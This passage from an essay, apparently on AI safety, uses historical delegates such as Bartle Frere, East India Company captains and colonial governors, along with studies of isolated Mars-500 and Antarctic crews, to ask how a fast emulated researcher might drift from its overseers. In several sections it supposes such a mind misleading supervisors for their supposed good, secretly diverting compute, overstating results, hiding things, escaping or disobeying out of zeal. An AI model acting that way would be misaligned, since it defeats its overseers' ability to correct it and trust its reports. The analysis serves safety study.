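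No cable yet connected South Africa with Europe. Despatches took four or five weeks to travel between London and Natal, the British colony next to the Zulu kingdom (Cope 1995, *The Origins of the Anglo-Zulu War*). Telegrams went by ship between Cape Town and the island of Madeira, which took about two weeks. A telegram Frere wrote on 5 November 1878 reached London on the 23rd (Hansard). A minister later told Parliament that, after the war broke out, the government paid steamship owners £2,750 to call at St Vincent, in the Cape Verde islands, to speed up telegrams (Hansard). The Spectator (20 September 1879) expected Cape Town to have a complete link to London by mid-October, too late for the war.

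London's wishes were fairly clear. In January 1878, Carnarvon told Frere that Britain could not have a South African war at that moment and that he must play for time. Carnarvon soon resigned, and his successor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, wrote in March that he wanted a peaceful settlement with the Zulu. In October, the Cabinet refused Frere's request for more troops, and Hicks Beach urged him to show forbearance. On 21 November, Hicks Beach told him that the Cabinet would now send troops to protect the colonists, but not for "a campaign of invasion and conquest".

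Frere's reports suggested the opposite. The Zulu had a border dispute with the Transvaal, a Boer republic that Britain had annexed in 1877. Sir Henry Bulwer, the Lieutenant-Governor of Natal, had arranged an inquiry, which largely supported the Zulu. Frere received its report in mid-July 1878 but did not announce the result until 11 December, when he presented it with an ultimatum that he expected to lead to war.

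In the meantime Frere described minor incidents as signs of Zulu aggression. In July, sons of a chief named Sihayo had crossed into Natal, seized two women who had fled there and taken them back to be executed. The Zulu king, Cetshwayo, offered £50 in compensation. Bulwer attached no political significance to the raid, and he had not even demanded a fine after a very similar incident in 1876. Frere presented the July raid as a deliberate test of British resolve. He also wrote repeatedly of evidence that Cetshwayo was leading a conspiracy of African rulers against white people, but Cope found that he never produced any.

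Historians disagree about what Frere wanted. Cope thinks he had come to see the Zulu kingdom as the great obstacle to confederation, on which he had staked his reputation, and that he might have hoped for a peerage if he succeeded. In Cope's view, Frere had to convince himself of the Zulu threat before he could convince London, so he was not simply lying. O'Connor, in *Sir Bartle Frere and the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879*, argues that Frere was mainly concerned with imperial defence. Frere expected a world war with Russia and wanted to secure the sea route to India first. In both accounts he believed he was serving Britain, and neither suggests that he acted for money.

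Frere was therefore an opportunist in the sense defined earlier, although not a greedy one. He had spoken in favour of a great South African empire in 1874, before anyone offered him the post, and he used his freedom there to pursue an aim he already had. But London's priorities had changed. Carnarvon had cared a great deal about confederation, while Hicks Beach doubted it would succeed. Frere drifted partly by holding to his original assignment after his principal had lost interest in it.

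### Would a cable have stopped him?

Hicks Beach was unsure whether slow communication caused the drift. In November 1878 he complained to the Prime Minister, Benjamin Disraeli, that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph, and added, "I don't know that I could with one".

A telegraph cable might have restrained Frere. With one, the instruction of 21 November would have reached him well before he delivered the ultimatum. He would have found it harder to go ahead against a fresh and explicit order, and harder to claim afterwards that London had left the matter to him. Hansard records that when Sir Charles Dilke moved a censure in the House of Commons in March 1879, one of his main charges was that Frere had sent the ultimatum without authority.

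But even with the slow mail, London missed a chance to stop him. Frere wrote on 30 September that he would have to send an ultimatum if the Zulu did not hand over Sihayo's sons, and his despatch arrived on 1 November. Cope calculates that a telegram forbidding the ultimatum, sent at once and carried by ship from Madeira, would have reached Natal before Frere's envoy set out on 4 December. Hicks Beach and his advisers sent no such telegram. They seem to have overlooked the mention of an ultimatum because the rest of the despatch was almost entirely about the supposed danger from the Zulu.

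Frere also had time to stop after the ultimatum. At the usual speed, the despatch of 21 November would have reached him by about 26 December, and the invasion did not begin until 11 January. O'Connor concludes that Frere knowingly disobeyed. Frere thought that backing down would look weak to the Zulu, and he relied on a quick victory to justify him. Cope agrees that the Colonial Office would almost certainly have forgiven a short and successful war. Instead, on 22 January, the Zulu destroyed a British force at Isandlwana.

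A cable would also have carried Frere's false alarms faster. On 18 November, London received a telegram in which he said the news from the Zulu kingdom was about as threatening as it could be short of actual fighting. Two days later the Cabinet reluctantly agreed to send the troops. The telegram helped him because it was urgent and short. Daily discussion with Frere might have led ministers who believed him to approve the war.

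London's doubts came from a source other than Frere. Bulwer sent home the border report and his own opinion that war was not imminent, and Hicks Beach relied on both when he first resisted Frere's request for troops. Dilke, arguing as an opponent, accused Frere of reporting the Transvaal government's desire for war while leaving out Natal's desire for peace. Even if he was right, Natal's view still reached London because Bulwer could write there himself.

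Bulwer waited just as long as Frere for letters from London, and lived closer to the Zulu, whose army would have attacked his colony first. Yet for most of 1878 he pursued the opposite policy to Frere's, proposing arbitration and opposing bringing in more troops. Frere eventually won his support for the ultimatum, after what Frere called a tedious process. One important difference between the two men was that Carnarvon had given Frere a mission that seemed to require the end of the Zulu kingdom.

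### What this means for fast minds

Delay alone predicts little about whether a fast mind would drift. Whether it would use a long subjective wait against its principal depends on what it wants and whether it expects the principal to discover and punish what it did. Anyone forecasting drift therefore has to identify a motive that would apply to an emulation.

Frere's motive is easier to imagine in an emulation than a Company servant's desire for private profit. He needed only a large assignment and great confidence that he knew how to carry it out. A principal who told an emulated researcher that humanity's survival depended on its project would be giving it a similar assignment. If the researcher then decided that its supervisors were too timid or too slow, it might mislead them in the belief that this was for their own good.

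Long delays may also have helped make Frere so confident. He joined the Indian service at nineteen, in the 1830s, and spent most of the next thirty-three years there. He came to believe that an official on the spot should act first and answer for it later. On a mission to Zanzibar in 1873, he threatened the sultan without authority to end the slave trade, and the Cabinet accepted the result. We cannot tell from one career whether he developed this attitude because mail was slow, or already had it and benefited from it under those conditions. If slow mail did cause it, that would matter a great deal for an emulation, which at *s* = 1,000 would live through thirty-three years in twelve days. Reviews after every subjective month would give it much less practice at deciding alone.

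## What would take the place of private profit and career ambition?

Private trade gave many of the East India Company's servants their reason to disobey. They bought and sold goods on their own account while doing the Company's business, and the Company permitted some of this. Until the late 1660s its ships took part in the "country trade" between Asian ports, for example by buying cotton cloth at Surat in western India and selling it at Batavia, now Jakarta. By 1680 the Company had left this trade to individuals. It kept the trade between Asia and England for itself, apart from limited cargo space for officers' and crews' own goods.

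*Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) describes how many servants went further than the Company allowed. Factors, the merchants who ran the Company's warehouses in Asia, "borrowed" its money to finance their own ventures and claimed its tax privileges for their own goods. Ships' officers smuggled more into England than their allotted space permitted, and captains took the Company's ships on detours between Asian ports to trade for themselves.

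The East India Company paid its employees little compared with what they could make by trading privately. Robert Clive, who later conquered Bengal for the Company, started in 1744 as a junior clerk on £5 a year. The chance to trade privately helped the Company recruit men for work that killed 15 to 20 per cent of them each sailing season.

### Why dismissal worked and bonds did not

Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that the Company's contracts worked because servants could trade privately using Company resources and could be dismissed. Salaries and the bonds that servants gave before they sailed served little purpose. She treats the Company's difficulty as a multi-task problem, in which each servant worked both for his employer and for himself.

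Private trade and dismissal probably depended on each other, because a dismissed servant lost his trading opportunities along with his salary. Suppose that cheating would bring him a gain *g*, that the chance of the directors catching and dismissing him is *p*, and that keeping his post is worth *V* more to him than his best alternative. If he cares only about money, he stays honest when

*p* × *V* > *g*

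Suppose *p*, the chance that a company servant is caught and dismissed for a fraud, is one in ten. If his post is worth only £100 more to him than a job in England, the threat of dismissal deters him from frauds worth less than £10. If private trade makes the post worth £5,000 more, it deters him from frauds worth less than £500. The figures are invented, but they show why directors might gain by letting their servants grow rich. They also suggest how dismissal could work despite the slow mail, since a dismissal that arrived two years late would still end a profitable career.

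A bond should have worked in the same way, by adding to what a dishonest servant would lose, but oaths and bonds did not stop officers from trading. In 1682 Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight*, complained that the Company made its men swear not to deal in the goods it reserved for itself, and then demanded a bond worth hundreds of pounds. He wrote that he would leave it to their own consciences how well they had kept the oath. He later became a captain and a private trader himself.

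Economists had argued that an employer who cannot easily measure an employee's main work should restrict the employee's other activities, because those activities will draw effort away from it. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, argue that when employees care about their reputations, freedom can instead strengthen their incentives and keep the employer from attracting mostly people of low ability. They apply the argument to both the Company's agents and American university staff. A professor is a closer model for an emulated researcher than a cotton merchant is, and many professors keep their posts in large part because they can choose their own topics.

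### When private trade helped the Company

Disobedient captains also did the Company some good. Erikson and Bearman used ships' logs and other records to reconstruct the routes of 4,572 Company voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains did not record their illegal trading, so the two sociologists inferred it from the ships' movements. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They left out ships that only went back and forth between two ports, since the Company sometimes hired out its vessels for such trips.

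By this measure, private trade accounted for 288 of 1,070 voyages from 1680 to 1764. A captain trading for himself needed to know local customs and officials. Consistent with this, private trade accounted for 27 of the 41 voyages under captains who already knew at least four of the regions on their route, but only 79 of the 303 under captains who knew none.

Erikson and Bearman then removed the private voyages from the network. Because removing any voyages thins a network, they also tested removing an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations. Without the private traders, the Company's Asian network split into two unconnected parts in the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728. Removing the comparison voyages always left a better-connected network. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover new ports. The routes they connected carried price news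 between regions and gave the Company other sources of supply when one failed.

The directors had not planned any of this. They complained constantly about late ships and offered bonuses to captains who returned on time. Because they leased their ships, they had to pay the owners for delays, and these payments may have reached 36 per cent of a season's profits. Erikson and Bearman measured connections between ports rather than profits, so their evidence that the Company gained overall is indirect.

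Actions that helped the Company could also be terrible for other people. In 1746 Captain Henry Kent landed twice at a port on or near Borneo that no other Company ship is known to have visited. On a voyage that began in 1752, he spent over three months in Madagascar buying enslaved people, although the Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. He crushed a small revolt among them, left with 145 captives on board, and sailed between so many ports that he missed the season for going home. The Company paid for the extra year.

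An emulated researcher might also help its principal by disobeying. According to *A Mathematical Lecturer for the City of London*, the Company's tolerance of private trade helped the trade in Asian manuscripts and curiosities to grow, which in turn helped the Company's science grow. An emulation that secretly spent months on a theory its supervisors had rejected could turn out to be right. However, a principal can tolerate unauthorised experiments only if the failures do little harm. The Company's directors could survive many late cargoes, but an alignment project might not be able to count on its failures being so minor.

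### The Dutch company's stricter rules

The Dutch East India Company tried harder to keep the country trade for itself. It lost control of its agents anyway, as the sociologist Julia Adams describes in *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men*, a 1996 article on which Erikson and Bearman draw. The directors ran their Asian business through a single headquarters at Batavia, which was close to the agents it supervised but was itself a delegate with its own interests. Officials there lived off existing sources of income and neglected new markets, above all direct trade with China, and Batavia became a centre of corruption.

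Adams also traces the loss of control to competition. As English trade in Asia grew, Dutch employees found more ways to send money home. In the terms used above, this raised *g*, because acquiring an illicit fortune was more worthwhile when they could get it back to Europe.

The Dutch company was less strict in practice than in policy, which complicates the contrast with the permissive English company. *A Colonial Tragedy* describes the Dutch company's own staff as a formidable competitor. Every ship returning from Asia carried a fortune in smuggled goods as well as the private cargo that the rules allowed, and inspectors would usually look away for a small tip. *Beyond Monopoly* adds that Dutch ships had far more room for private tea than other companies allowed. Reserving the country trade for the company did not prevent smuggling, and it meant that the Dutch directors gave up new routes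 that private traders might have opened.

### Promotion as a reward

Colonial governors hoped for promotion to a better colony. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2017) studies what happened when promotion depended partly on whom a governor knew. It covers 456 governors in 70 British colonies, excluding India, from 1854 to 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies chose governors at his own discretion. That year, the Warren Fisher reform gave an independent board oversight of their appointment.

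Xu counted a governor as connected to the Secretary of State if the two men shared ancestors, both belonged to a group such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Secretaries stayed in office for about three years on average, so an election or a cabinet reshuffle in London could give a governor a connection or end one. Xu could therefore compare the same governor during periods with and without a connection.

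Before 1930, the same governor earned about 10 per cent more when he was connected. Each post had a fixed salary, so the extra money came from moving to a better-paid one. But when he was connected, he raised about 4 per cent less revenue a year in the same post, granted more exemptions from trade taxes, and was less likely to receive a public honour. The gaps in promotion and performance disappeared after 1930.

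London expected colonies to pay their own way, so a governor who taxed less served his principal less well on this point, though he was not necessarily worse for the people of the colony. A governor with a friend in London probably taxed less because he had less need to earn his promotion. Secretaries who favoured their own circle also paid less attention to ability. Some of the effects may have lasted. Xu estimates that each additional year under a connected governor before 1930 lowered a former colony's tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7 percentage points of GDP.

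This result is awkward for the plan to upload a trusted researcher, because the project's founders would be giving its most important post to someone they know. Xu points out that patronage can help in theory, since a principal may have private knowledge of a friend's abilities and a loyal delegate may be less inclined to cheat. In the Colonial Office, however, the harm seems to have outweighed these benefits. An emulation would be in much the same position as a connected governor if it felt sure its friends would keep it running whatever it produced.

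### What an emulated researcher could want

An emulation would need computers to run on, and somebody would have to pay for them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a competitive economy in which emulations work for wages and pay for their own hardware. Because good workers are cheap to copy, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running. The profit motive would survive in that economy, since an emulation could embezzle money or sell secrets to buy itself more computing time.

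An emulated researcher in a closed project might have no wages and nothing to buy. It would still have the desires of the person whose brain was scanned, at least at first, and some of them could take the place of the servant's fortune.

Running time is the closest equivalent to money. At the $8,000 per subjective hour derived earlier from Schons's hardware estimate, a subjective year would cost about $70 million. An emulation that wanted to go on living would therefore want something very expensive from its principal, and it might be able to steal some. At *s* = 1,000 it would live through about nineteen years in a calendar week. If it secretly spent 5 per cent of that time on its own projects, they would get almost a subjective year every week. Captains did much the same when they kept the Company's ships in Asia for an extra season.

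An emulation might also want more computing power than it needed to run, to do larger experiments or think faster than its colleagues. It could get more by exaggerating how promising its results were. Even an emulation that cared only about its assigned problem would be tempted to do this, because more computing power would help it solve the problem.

The chance to have more copies of itself is a less certain motive for an emulation. It might want them out of something like family feeling, or because they would share its opinions and could outvote colleagues who disagreed. But each copy would be a separate mind from the moment it started, and might soon compete with it for processors.

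Freedom could matter more than any of these to an emulation that had not chosen its situation. In 2025 one defender of emulation as a route to alignment conceded that an emulation might scheme against its original if the original made it work constantly for no reward, or might try to escape and take back the life it remembered as its own. The same writer was confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and promised never to exploit an emulation. But an emulation might feel no such affection for an employer, so an organisation that ran one would have to earn its goodwill in some other way.

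Scientists also work for credit, and scanning a scientist's brain would not remove the desire for it. An emulation might overstate a result or play down a colleague's contribution, as living researchers sometimes do. Secrecy could make this worse, because an emulation that could not publish would depend entirely on its supervisors for recognition and so have more reason to impress them.

Finally, it might want a theory or a cause to win. A physicist who has defended an unpopular theory for twenty years may want it vindicated more than she wants a salary. Someone who joined a project to prevent human extinction may care more about preventing extinction than about anything the project could offer them.

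### What a principal would lose

Removing private profit would remove the motive behind much of the Company's trouble, but it would also remove the reward that made its delegates fear dismissal. In the inequality, both *g* and *V* fall. If the emulation wanted nothing else, both would be zero, and its principal would not need to threaten it. The danger is that the emulation could still gain a great deal by disobeying while its principal controls nothing it would mind losing.

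Private traders had something to lose if the Company failed. Erikson and Bearman compare them to spiders spinning webs between trees, with the Company's official routes as the trees. A captain needed the Company's ship, crew and protection from local taxes to make his own money, so he had no wish to destroy his employer even though he cheated it.

An emulation that could run only on its principal's computers would have a similar stake in the principal's survival, which would give the principal a strong hold over it. That hold would weaken if a rival offered to run the emulation on better terms in exchange for the project's secrets. The principal would then face the problem that the Dutch directors had with the English.

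A principal could deliberately create rewards, such as letting an emulation spend a tenth of its time on any topic it liked, publish under its own name, or earn more running time through good work. Such a post would resemble a professorship. Rewards could also follow quickly, because six subjective years, the length of a governor's term, take a little over two days at *s* = 1,000. But a bonus at the end of the calendar year would arrive after up to a thousand subjective years, by which time the emulation might have stopped caring about it. Rewards given out of friendship would encourage good work as little as promotion did for a well-connected governor.

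Free time is also a risky reward. A free subjective year might keep an emulation honest, because it would not want to lose the next one. But a year of experience with little supervision could also make its values more likely to change. A principal could reduce this risk by offering many short breaks rather than one long one, or by giving credit instead, which takes no extra running time.

### A delegate who wants nothing for itself

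A delegate with no private interests may still cause trouble. Bartle Frere started a war without seeking money. General Charles Gordon is a clearer case, because he had little interest in either money or promotion. In 1874 the ruler of Egypt offered him £10,000 a year to govern a province in what is now South Sudan, but he accepted only £2,000. Ten years later the British government sent him to Khartoum to arrange the withdrawal of Egyptian garrisons from the Sudan, where a religious leader known as the Mahdi was leading a revolt.

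Gordon's instructions were ambiguous, but he soon began urging Britain to defeat the Mahdi. He stayed in Khartoum until the Mahdi's army captured the city and killed him. A telegraph line connected him with Cairo for the first few weeks, so slow communication does not explain why he began to depart from the plan. In his journal he admitted to having been very insubordinate, and wrote that if he were chief he would never employ himself.

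A zealot may be an excellent delegate who works long hours and never steals, as long as his cause matches the principal's. The trouble starts when they disagree about what the cause requires. A principal can offer a greedy delegate more money, but a zealot who believes that lives depend on his disobedience will not obey for a bonus. The threat of dismissal might keep him obedient for years, because he would lose the chance to do more for the cause. But if he believes that a single act would secure the cause for good, he no longer needs the post, so *V* is close to zero just when *g* is greatest.

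The way a project chose its researchers could make this more likely. Volunteers for emulation might have to let technicians destroy their brains to scan them, and then work for subjective decades without ordinary pay. People who would accept those terms to prevent human extinction would probably have strong views about how to do it. Screening out everyone who cared about money or status would leave the project with an even larger share of such people.

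One critic of uploading argued that some people would be dangerous even if copied perfectly, and included among the examples preachers who seemed pleased that hell exists. A defender replied that a project should emulate more than ten people, so that the rest could band together against any who turned out badly. That would probably help against a cruel or selfish emulation, because the others would have no reason to join it, but it would help less against a sincere zealot if the project had recruited all of them for their devotion to the same cause.

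## Can a mind with no local society around it be captured?

A delegate can bring greed or zeal from home, but local capture, the drift caused by ties to people where the delegate works, requires other people to be there. An emulation running alone on its principal's computers would have no one around it, so it may seem safe from at least this cause of drift.

### How a posting could change a delegate

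In 1613, the East India Company opened a trading post at Surat, the main port of the Mughal empire in India. It had no fort there, and local officials could withdraw its permission to trade. Its merchants bought goods through Indian brokers and borrowed from Indian moneylenders.

Capture could then happen in steps. A merchant needed the goodwill of his brokers and lenders. Learning their language helped him bargain, but it also meant that his employers knew the place mainly through him. No Englishwomen lived in the trading posts, and some merchants formed lasting relationships with local women. A wife's family might depend on a patron such as the governor for its position. An order from London that hurt the patron would then also hurt the merchant's family. He might carry out the order slowly, then write home to argue against it, and eventually believe it was wrong.

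None of the early steps toward capture was disloyal. The Company wanted men who spoke the language and had friends at court, so it could hardly forbid the ties that might later shift their loyalties.

James Achilles Kirkpatrick, who represented the Company at the court of Hyderabad from the late 1790s, went through most of these steps. He spoke Persian, converted to Islam and married a young noblewoman related to a leading minister. Lord Wellesley, the governor-general, ordered inquiries into the marriage. Kirkpatrick kept his post and negotiated treaties that greatly increased the Company's power in Hyderabad, but he came to dislike Wellesley's aggressive treatment of Indian rulers. He may have changed his mind because of his new family, or because he saw the effects of that treatment up close.

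### The household at Surat

The Company tried to keep its early merchants English by sending a small piece of English society with them. Each trading post was a single household, whose members were supposed to live, eat and work under one roof. In March 1616, the household at Surat had twelve English residents in a city of perhaps 200,000 people. The directors asked about applicants' character as well as their experience, and preferred older men. In 1610 they instructed one chief merchant to gather his "whole family", meaning the merchants under him, for prayers every morning and evening.

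The directors' main fear was scandal, because a household with a bad name might lose its permission to trade. Sir Thomas Roe, an English ambassador who reached India in 1615, soon heard complaints from the emperor's son about Englishmen drinking, quarrelling and drawing swords in the Surat custom house. But the directors also feared capture. The Portuguese were their rivals at the Mughal court, and the directors expected Jesuit priests to try to win over the Company's men. In 1614, after hearing William Lesk preach every Friday for a summer, they chose him to live at Surat and oppose the Jesuits.

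Lesk arrived in August 1615. In January 1617, seven members of the household signed a record of his misconduct and asked the commander of the fleet to take him home. They testified that he drank alone in his room, visited brothels and fought with a young man of the house. Soon afterwards he horsewhipped an Indian broker who would not give him goods for nothing, and went looking for the chief merchant with a knife hidden in his clothes.

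Nothing in the record suggests that the Jesuits or anyone else in Surat had won Lesk over. He went wrong while living in the household that was meant to keep its members in order. The other members put up with him for months, partly to avoid a scandal and possibly because some of them visited the same brothels.

A prostitute from outside the household helped to end this. Three days before the merchants drew up their record, she came to the house to complain that Lesk had paid her in counterfeit money. If the Company could have sealed the household off from the city, it would have kept out both the Jesuits and the woman who exposed its preacher.

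### Who would be local to a fast mind?

A solitary emulation would have no brokers, in-laws or patrons to capture it, so stories of envoys who shifted their loyalty to their host courts give no reason to expect it to drift.

Whether someone is local to a fast mind, however, depends more on their speed than on their location. Suppose a human outsider tried to befriend an emulation running at *s* = 1,000 by exchanging one message a day. The emulation would hear from its friend once every 2.7 subjective years, and a hundred messages would take 274 subjective years. The outsider would have as much trouble keeping up as the supervisor does. Long friendship, which may have changed some envoys' loyalties, would be almost impossible, although a bribe or a persuasive argument might need only one message.

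An emulation's neighbours could be other minds running at the same speed, such as fellow researchers, a rival project's emulations or fast AI systems that it used in its work. It could spend decades with them in a calendar fortnight, and would depend on them for conversation, help and respect, much as the merchant depended on his brokers. If some of them wanted things that its principal did not, capture could follow the same steps as before. Only complete isolation would make an emulation safe from capture by neighbours, and a human mind might not stay sane for long in isolation.

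### Ten years in a house without internet

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty in a discussion of plans to hand important decisions to simulated people after they had thought for a very long time, perhaps ten thousand years. He imagined a proposal to lock safety researchers in an isolated house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with. He thought his colleagues would immediately see flaws in this plan beyond the loss of the researchers' other work. But if the proposal used a simulation instead of a house, he expected people to think about it more abstractly and accept it more readily.

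Armstrong thought the simulation would probably be worse than the house, because it would be a stranger place to live and somebody outside might be able to alter the researchers' thoughts, emotions and tiredness. He was not sure how he would react to knowing that.

He also described what the researchers would lose. People who work on AI safety today belong to institutions with different cultures and approaches, and they receive criticism from inside and outside their field. He thought this contact keeps their morality grounded. He expected to fail if he tried to preserve his values using only what he had inside a simulation, though he thought the right social arrangements might succeed. Planning those arrangements would take many psychologists and some anthropologists. He was more comfortable with short, narrow tasks, such as giving copies of himself a subjective week to prove a theorem.

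Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, asked why anyone needed to solve the problem beforehand, since the simulated researchers could spend their first few years working out how to protect themselves from later drift. Armstrong answered that he had already found faults in such schemes that other people had not expected, and that a scheme run by those people would have failed.

Dai's suggestion would also leave the researchers unprotected during those first years, and any change in their values could affect which protections they chose. A principal could reduce the risk by stopping the emulations once they had a plan. At *s* = 1,000, three subjective years take about 26 hours, so outsiders could read the plan the day after the work began.

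Dai also pointed out that the outside world changes people's values. He expected people would soon have to live in real surroundings strange enough to make their values drift. A better virtual environment might not be hard to build, in which case the safest course would be to move into it early and reduce the remaining risks from there.

This reply helps more if one compares drift per year of thought than if one compares drift by a given date. If researchers need ten years of thought to solve a problem, they will live through those ten years whether they work in an office or in a simulation, so the simulation only has to cause less drift per year than the office would. But a principal may care more about how far apart the two sides are on a given date. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 would then have to drift, per year it experiences, at most a thousandth as much as its principal does to change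 no more than the principal by that date.

People in the same society also tend to change together. If a new technology alters everyone's values, including the principal's, an ordinary employee may still want roughly what the principal wants. A researcher sealed off from that society who kept the old values perfectly would disagree with both. Bartle Frere had a similar problem when he held to the plan for a South African confederation after London lost interest.

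Dai thought that a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad, so he thought it more urgent to decide how a group of virtual people should start out. He and Armstrong agreed that the social side was difficult, and Dai suspected that a small group might not be enough. Another participant proposed a virtual town with at least thirty inhabitants and ideally a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families. In that participant's example, the team needed five years of thought but was only one week ahead of its rivals, which implies a speed-up of about 260. The town might keep its inhabitants sane, but only by giving them the local society that isolation was supposed to remove.

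### Crews cut off from home

Nobody has studied safety researchers confined to a house for ten years, but space and polar researchers have followed small crews through months of confinement, sometimes adding delays to the crews' messages. The last column of the table shows how quickly an emulation at *s* = 1,000 would live through the same length of time.

| Crew | People | Duration | Delay each way | At *s* = 1,000 |
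|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-500 pilot, Moscow | 6 men | 105 days | 20 minutes, last 35 days | 2.5 hours |
| SIRIUS-19, Moscow | 3 women, 3 men | 120 days | 5 minutes, days 11–108 | 2.9 hours |
| International Space Station | 12 men on several missions | 168–215 days | None | 4–5 hours |
| Concordia Station, Antarctica | 9–12 respondents | 10 months | None added | 7 hours |
| Mars-500 main mission, Moscow | 6 men | 520 days | Varied, days 54–470 | 12.5 hours |

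The main Mars-500 mission simulated a flight to Mars and back inside a sealed facility. Basner, Dinges and colleagues gave the crew weekly questionnaires and published the results in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014). The men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. Two men accounted for 85 per cent of the reported conflicts. One man reported symptoms of depression, usually very mild, in 93 per cent of the weeks, while two others showed no disturbance or distress.

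Mission control was the crew's principal, so its relations with the crew are the closest these experiments come to the East India Company's problem. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes a "detachment" that developed during Mars-500. Once the men realised they could solve problems without harming the mission, they told mission control less about their needs and made more decisions themselves. The delays also caused mistrust. Neither side could quickly check what the other thought, so both began to act on assumptions.

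The same researchers found a similar pattern in SIRIUS-19, which simulated a mission to the Moon. The crew could telephone mission control without delay only in the first and last ten days. They talked for 11 hours in the first ten days and 1 hour 17 minutes in the last ten. Their video messages also contained fewer requests and mentions of problems as the mission went on.

Supolkina and colleagues explain this partly as successful adaptation, because an experienced crew needs less help. The crew was also settling in during the first ten days, when any crew would have a lot to ask. Still, the crew did not go back to long calls when the delay ended, which is what one would expect if deciding alone had become a habit, as it may have for Frere. A supervisor would have reason to worry about such silence in an emulation even if the cause was harmless, since an emulation that had begun to hide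 things might be just as quiet.

Other researchers measured the crews' values with a questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble imaginary people. Sandal and Bye (2015), in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, found that the Mars-500 crew came to care less about tradition, stimulation and benevolence (the welfare of the people around them). They came to value self-direction more, which fits their growing independence from mission control.

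Some of these changes may be temporary. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) found that the importance astronauts placed on benevolence fell until about the middle of a mission and then recovered. The importance of pleasure and of power, meaning status and control over others, rose and then fell. A week or so after landing, the astronauts' priorities were close to what they had been before launch, except that power mattered more. In a 180-day Chinese confinement experiment with four people, power became steadily less important. Isolation seems to shift people's priorities, but the direction may depend on the crew and its circumstances.

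Isolated groups don't always come to think alike, either. In *Personal values and crew compatibility*, Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011) looked for groupthink, in which members of a close group stop questioning one another, in the 105-day Mars-500 pilot. The crew did not come to see their values as more similar. In the last 35 days, when they had more autonomy and their messages took longer, they attributed more tension to differences in values. In an early analysis of the 520-day mission, however, the crew did come to see one another as more alike in most values.

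In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) surveyed the winter crew at Concordia, a French and Italian station in Antarctica, four times and used sensors to record who spent time near whom. Loneliness, mistrust and conflict increased during the winter, and cohesion fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale from each survey to the next. Crew members increasingly kept to others of their own nationality, especially by the ninth month. They also reported more conflict and more suspicious thoughts when they had more contact with others, so company did not reliably make isolation easier.

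Isolated people may also become less active. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* reports that people wintering at Concordia used every coping strategy in the study less in midwinter. An emulated researcher in that state would probably not betray anyone, but might get little research done.

### From months to decades

At *s* = 1,000, an emulation would live through the longest of these missions in half a day. Thirty subjective years would be 21 times as long as Mars-500, and extending the trends that far would be reckless. The astronauts' benevolence declined in the first half of their missions and then recovered, so anyone who had measured only the first half would have wrongly predicted a continuing decline.

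The astronauts' benevolence may have recovered because they were about to go home. They knew roughly when they would land, and their families were waiting. The Mars-500 volunteers could leave whenever they wanted. An emulation might have no release date and no home to return to. If so, the middle of a mission, when benevolence was lowest, may be a better guide to its state than the end. But the crews also endured hardships that a virtual environment could avoid, such as cramped rooms, poor food and, in Antarctica, thin air and months of darkness.

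The samples are also very small, and the people in them reacted differently from one another. If two men in six can get through 520 days without distress, careful selection might find people who would cope for much longer. But nobody knows whether the person who copes best after one year would still cope after twenty. Sandal and Smith note that personal values are generally fairly stable over a lifetime. That is mildly reassuring, but the generalisation is based mostly on people who lived among families, colleagues and neighbours.

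These experiments are most informative about changes that happen quickly. SIRIUS-19 showed that a crew with no local society could lose much of its interest in talking to its principal within four months, which an emulation at *s* = 1,000 would live through in under three hours. The experiments provide very little evidence about slow changes in what people ultimately care about, because they ended too soon and did not test whether anyone had become disloyal.

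### Value change without a captor

An emulation's values can change even if nobody tries to win it over. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, lists four common causes of such change in humans, none of which requires a foreign court. People's goals can shift with biological changes such as hunger, with age (in partly predictable ways), under social pressure, and in response to new information or arguments.

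Any group of emulations would still be subject to social pressure. Ten researchers sealed off together could gradually agree on something none of them believed at the start, with no outsider to tell them it sounded odd. They could also split into factions, as the Concordia crew did. Local capture usually serves someone other than the principal, but a group can change its members without anyone intending it or gaining from it.

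Surroundings can have a similar effect. Sandal and Smith describe research suggesting that people commonly care less about values they cannot pursue where they are. An emulation that could not look after its children or walk in a forest might slowly stop minding. If its concern for humanity rested partly on such attachments, that concern might weaken too.

Reflection is harder to guard against. A person who thinks about ethics for thirty years may change her mind because she has found better arguments, and her principal might even be glad of it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that something may have gone wrong if a mind's conclusion depends on the order in which it met the arguments, when by its own standards the order should not matter. An organisation that feared drift enough could forbid philosophical inquiry altogether. That might suit an emulation employed as a guard, but a researcher working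 out what AI systems should pursue would have to think about the questions most likely to change her.

The research problem itself could change a researcher's goals. People state their goals using concepts, and studying a concept can change what they mean by it. Suppose she enters the project determined to protect human freedom and spends ten subjective years building a precise theory of freedom. Her final definition might permit kinds of manipulation that would have horrified her at the beginning. She would sincerely believe her goal had never changed, so asking whether she was still loyal to it would not reveal the change.

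Whoever runs the virtual environment could still capture the mind. An emulation's hunger, tiredness and ageing would depend on settings that somebody else controls. A technician who kept an emulation cheerful to improve its output might also alter what it cared about. An AI system that filled in the details of a virtual town could influence every inhabitant through what they saw and heard, which is why the town's proposer specified an AI that was not trying to manipulate them.

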